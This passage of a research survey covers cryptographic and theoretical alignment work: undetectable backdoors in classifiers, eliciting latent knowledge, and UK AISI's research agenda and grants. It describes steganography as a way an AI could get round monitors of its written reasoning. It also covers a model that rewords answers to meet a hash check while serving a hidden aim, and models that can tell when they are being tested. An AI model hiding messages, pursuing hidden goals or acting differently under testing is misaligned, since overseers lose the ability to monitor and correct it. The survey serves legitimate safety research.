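Eliciting latent knowledge differs from the other problems most clearly in lacking a definition. A proof that an AI reports what it knows would need a mathematical statement of what it knows, and nobody has one. Aaronson makes the same objection about debate. Theorems like IP = PSPACE apply to mathematical statements, but "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is not one, and he suspects that formalising it is most of the problem. After listing attacks on filters and other work on alignment, Vaikuntanathan complains on a slide that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

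Theorists who work on debate avoid this by treating human judgement as an oracle, whose answers they take as given. They can then ask exact questions, such as how much computing power each side needs. People's systematic mistakes become a separate problem, which UK AISI lists as unsolved.

Aaronson's career is a small test of this explanation. OpenAI was keenest on debate, but he thinks he is probably best known in AI safety for watermarking, where he could define success exactly. Some of his alignment colleagues told him that they cared about a superintelligence wiping out humanity, and not so much about students cheating on essays. He replied that watermarking raises a deep question about whether one can mark an AI so that its outputs always remain recognisable. Still, as his colleagues' complaint suggests, researchers who choose problems by how well they can define them may miss the most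 important ones.

The 2022 definition of a backdoor was precise, but it allows a key that gives its holder no real power. Vaikuntanathan now also requires that it be hard for anyone without the key to do what its holder can do. With this requirement, he lists as an open question whether any classifier can carry a white-box undetectable backdoor, and thanks Christ and Gunn for raising it. He co-wrote the paper that had seemed to answer the question. Aaronson also mentions technical problems that Gunn, Christ and Vafa pointed out in the 2022 paper, and thinks that resolving them will take more work.

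The flaw seems to have helped the subject grow. Vafa later wrote the 2026 paper on colliding inputs with Bogdanov and Rosen. The definition was precise enough to give researchers an exact claim to correct. By contrast, critics of a proposal about what an AI "knows" usually end up arguing about what the word means.

A precise definition is still not enough. The 2015 version of corrigibility has one, but the limits of efficient computation play no role in it. The agent with the button fails because of what it values and would fail in the same way with any amount of computing power, so hardness assumptions are irrelevant. Each of the other three problems that attracted theorists combines a precise statement with a party whose computing power is limited. Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture, on which Aaronson and Dunbar have worked, also fits, because it is about explanations that an efficient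 algorithm can check. This combination is the best explanation on the present evidence, but five or six examples are too few to establish it.

### Hardness assumptions, theory conferences and a small community

Cryptographers had most of the tools they needed for the 2022 paper, including signatures from any one-way function and, since 2020, the hidden layers of Continuous Learning With Errors. The idea behind mitigation also came from cryptography. Cryptographers had long replaced one question with several random ones to show that a problem is as hard on average as in the worst case, and Goldwasser told the OpenAI Forum that one could reverse this technique to avoid backdoors.

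Vaikuntanathan's interest in embeddings began with hashing. In 2021 Apple presented NeuralHash, a program that turns a photo into a short code that a phone can compare with a database. An attacker could change a photo slightly so that its code changes completely, which hides the photo, or find a harmless photo with the same code as a forbidden one, which frames the harmless photo's owner. Vaikuntanathan and others set out to build a hash for which no efficient attacker can do either.

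A random matrix like the first layer in the colliding-input backdoor works as such a hash, but the proof needs a new assumption about how hard it is to find colliding inputs. According to Vaikuntanathan, the usual assumptions, even those about lattices, were not enough for this proof, although the 2026 paper on colliding inputs does rely on lattice problems. He presents the backdoor in the matrix as a twist on this work on hashes. He also told colleagues that work on AI would need new hard problems, so the chance to find some may have been part of the appeal.

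Publication is another possible motive. Goldwasser and colleagues published the 2022 paper at FOCS, and the theory of mitigation appeared at STOC. Both are leading conferences in theoretical computer science, where a new definition with a surprising theorem does well. None of the researchers mentions this as a reason, but people rarely do. ARC's 2024 paper also has many theorems but did not attract followers, which suggests that theorems alone are not enough.

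A simpler explanation is that only a few people were involved, so what looks like a trend among cryptographers may only reflect the interests of a few friends and former students. Zamir worked on backdoors, watermarks and messages that a filter can't detect. Goldwasser worked on backdoors, mitigation, filters and models that prove their answers correct. Money and employment mattered as well. Aaronson came to this work through a job at OpenAI, and now runs his group on a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety.

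Cryptographers may have been drawn to this problem because it involves secrets and limits on computation. If so, the case that alignment researchers care about most lacks the part that cryptographers found easiest to work with, because nobody holds a key to a hidden goal that formed naturally.

### Who has used ARC's game

Many researchers have built on the 2022 definition of an undetectable backdoor. Kalavasis, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues could each start from it and ask which other networks might contain one.

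ARC's game has had much less influence on research. As of late 2026, no published paper appears to have extended it or answered its open questions. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* and Kaneko cite it only to contrast it with their own settings.

Part of the reason may be that it is two years younger. The remaining questions also look hard, and ARC has moved on to other work. Its open problems did find one sponsor, the British government.

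### The UK AI Security Institute's questions

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025. Its expert advisers include Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. On the fund's website, Goldwasser says that provable guarantees are fundamental because AI is an attractive target for adversarial attacks. Lincoln wants proofs because a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, a reason that also applies to hidden goals produced by ordinary training, without an attacker.

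UK AISI published a research agenda with the fund, and said that it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated, according to UK AISI's introduction on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* covers two topics. One is steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary text, which an AI could use to get round people who monitor its written reasoning. UK AISI notes that strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has available for one step, so it is unclear whether a model could learn them or whether training would push it to. The other topic is backdoors, with six questions:

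- Can researchers improve the formal notions of defence?
- When is defence possible?
- Can further training remove a backdoor?
- What other methods might work?
- Is there a natural class of functions that an efficient defender can protect but an efficient learner can't learn?
- Can someone plant an undetectable backdoor in a network without the special structure that cosine units provide?

UK AISI took the question about a natural class from Christiano and colleagues and calls it a central theoretical challenge. The 2026 papers on deeper networks are relevant to the question about cosine units.

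UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* also lists backdoors, along with debate, heuristic arguments and several other topics. It has ten questions on debate and five on backdoors. One of the five is whether a backdoor could serve as a security measure, for example by preventing a model from considering certain harmful plans. This idea is similar to Aaronson's shutdown phrase. Neither part of the agenda lists corrigibility or eliciting latent knowledge as a separate topic.

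Another question on this list could change how the theorems apply to real models. Suppose future tools let people understand a network as a small circuit that calls larger parts they don't understand. Encryption usually takes large circuits, so the small one may have no room to hide anything cryptographically. UK AISI asks whether the results on how hard backdoors are to detect would still hold then. The answer probably depends on what the larger parts may contain, since a signature verifier would easily fit in one.

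UK AISI also tries to restate problems about hidden goals in terms that theorists can use. One example is a model that gives good research advice but, when several answers are equally good, always picks the one that serves its own aim. To reduce this freedom, developers could accept only answers whose hash, a short code computed from the text, has a required value. UK AISI points out that the model could reword its preferred answer until the hash matched, which would take about a thousand attempts with a ten-bit hash. A useful restriction would have to apply to an answer's content rather than its wording, and nobody knows how to define such a restriction.

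### Grants

The first awards came in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the call drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and chose 60. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

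UK AISI's announcement describes three of the projects, none of which is about backdoors. One is an AI system designed to be safe because it has little agency, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third aims to make training more predictable. The other 57 may include some work on backdoors, but no grant specifically for backdoor theory is widely known.

A project on test awareness comes closer to the problem of hidden goals. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received two years of funding, enough for five full-time researchers, to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. A deceptively aligned model would need this ability. The project aims to measure it in real models and doesn't rely on cryptography. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced grants to two of its researchers for work on trustworthy and secure AI.

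It is too early to tell whether the fund has brought more cryptographers into alignment. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says on the programme's main page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.
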